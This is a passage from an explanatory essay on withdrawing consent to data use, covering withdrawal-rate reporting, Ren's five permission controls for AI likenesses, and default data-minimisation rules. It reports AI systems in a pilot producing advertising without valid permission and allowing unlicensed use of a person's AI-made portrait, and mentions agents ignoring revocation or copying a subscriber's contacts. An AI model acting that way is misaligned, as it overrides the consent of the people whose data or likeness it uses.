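None of these designs helps if withdrawals fail, so companies could publish how many people start to withdraw, how many finish and how many withdrawals take effect. Suppose 1,000 people start, 850 finish, and the company carries out 90% of those requests. Then 765 people succeed and nearly a quarter of those who tried do not, which a count of completed forms alone would not show.

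The company can supply the first two numbers from its own records, but it can't count failures it hasn't noticed. Outside testers would have to open accounts, withdraw consent, and check whether the company stopped using their data. To check this for AI training, they would need access to the company's data. CalPrivacy's December proposal would expand what companies must report about opt-out signals, a modest step in this direction.

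Companies could manipulate published withdrawal rates. If regulators treated a low rate as a good sign, companies would have a reason to hide the withdrawal button. If regulators treated a high rate as proof of an easy process, companies could count trivial changes as withdrawals. Completion and failure rates are harder to manipulate, as long as outsiders measure them. Zhang and Xu's certification scheme would also penalize an agent that ignored revocation by removing its protected access to platforms, even if no user complained.

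### Checking permission at every use

Software can also check a permission each time someone relies on it, without asking the person again. Ren (2026), in *Consent as Continuing Governance*, applies this idea to AI images of real people and proposes five controls:

- **Scope:** the system checks every use against the purpose, channel and period that the person agreed to.
- **Provenance:** a record shows where the image came from and how anyone changed it.
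- **Attribution:** the image carries information about its AI origin and the rights in it.
- **Settlement:** records of use match the agreed payment.
- **Revocation:** the person can narrow or withdraw permission, and later requests fail.

Ren tested how five AI systems handle the scope, provenance and revocation of permission in 1,014 runs, with Ren's own face as the only likeness. In the main test, the systems had to apply a rule requiring a real person's valid permission to use their likeness. They allowed all 60 authorized requests and none of the 300 unauthorized ones, which included 60 where the record showed that permission had been withdrawn.

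Without the rule, the systems wrote advertising material in 12 of 75 runs that lacked valid permission, though never after a recorded refusal or withdrawal. Some systems applied the rule but still wrongly allowed unlicensed use of an AI-generated portrait of Ren when a record described it as AI-made. They reasoned that the picture didn't show a real person.

The results are encouraging, but only about whether a system acts on a withdrawal it has been told about. Ren supplied the license record as text in each request, so the pilot didn't test whether notice of a withdrawal reaches the system, which was often the step that failed in the audit of cookie consent. The pilot also involved a single face and asked for decisions or written briefs, not finished images.

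### Better rules or more choices?

All these designs still depend on action by users or their representatives. Kochar and colleagues would instead make it an enforceable default that companies collect, use and share only the data a task requires, with exceptions only for people who have demonstrably given informed consent. A rule like that protects people who have never opened a settings menu, including the subscriber's colleagues, who have no settings to open. A regulator can also inspect a company's systems for hidden copying, which users could not see however often they were prompted.

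The usual objection is that such rules are paternalistic. Hutton and Henderson cite the legal scholar Daniel Solove, who argues that the rules deny people the freedom to consent to uses that would benefit them. His argument is a good reason to allow exceptions, but it gives little support to the current defaults, which companies also chose for other people.

A stronger reply is that no rule suits everyone. A woman hiding from a violent former partner may need her photographs removed from a lawful system that almost everyone else is happy with. Lawmakers also make mistakes and change their minds, as the EU governments' plan to loosen the GDPR for AI shows. A person who can leave doesn't have to wait for the law to change.

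So people need a way out even under good rules, but they would need it for fewer problems. If the law prevented an agent from copying the subscriber's contacts, he would need his off-switch mainly for problems he would notice himself, such as wrong hotel bookings, unwanted purchases or an assistant he no longer liked.
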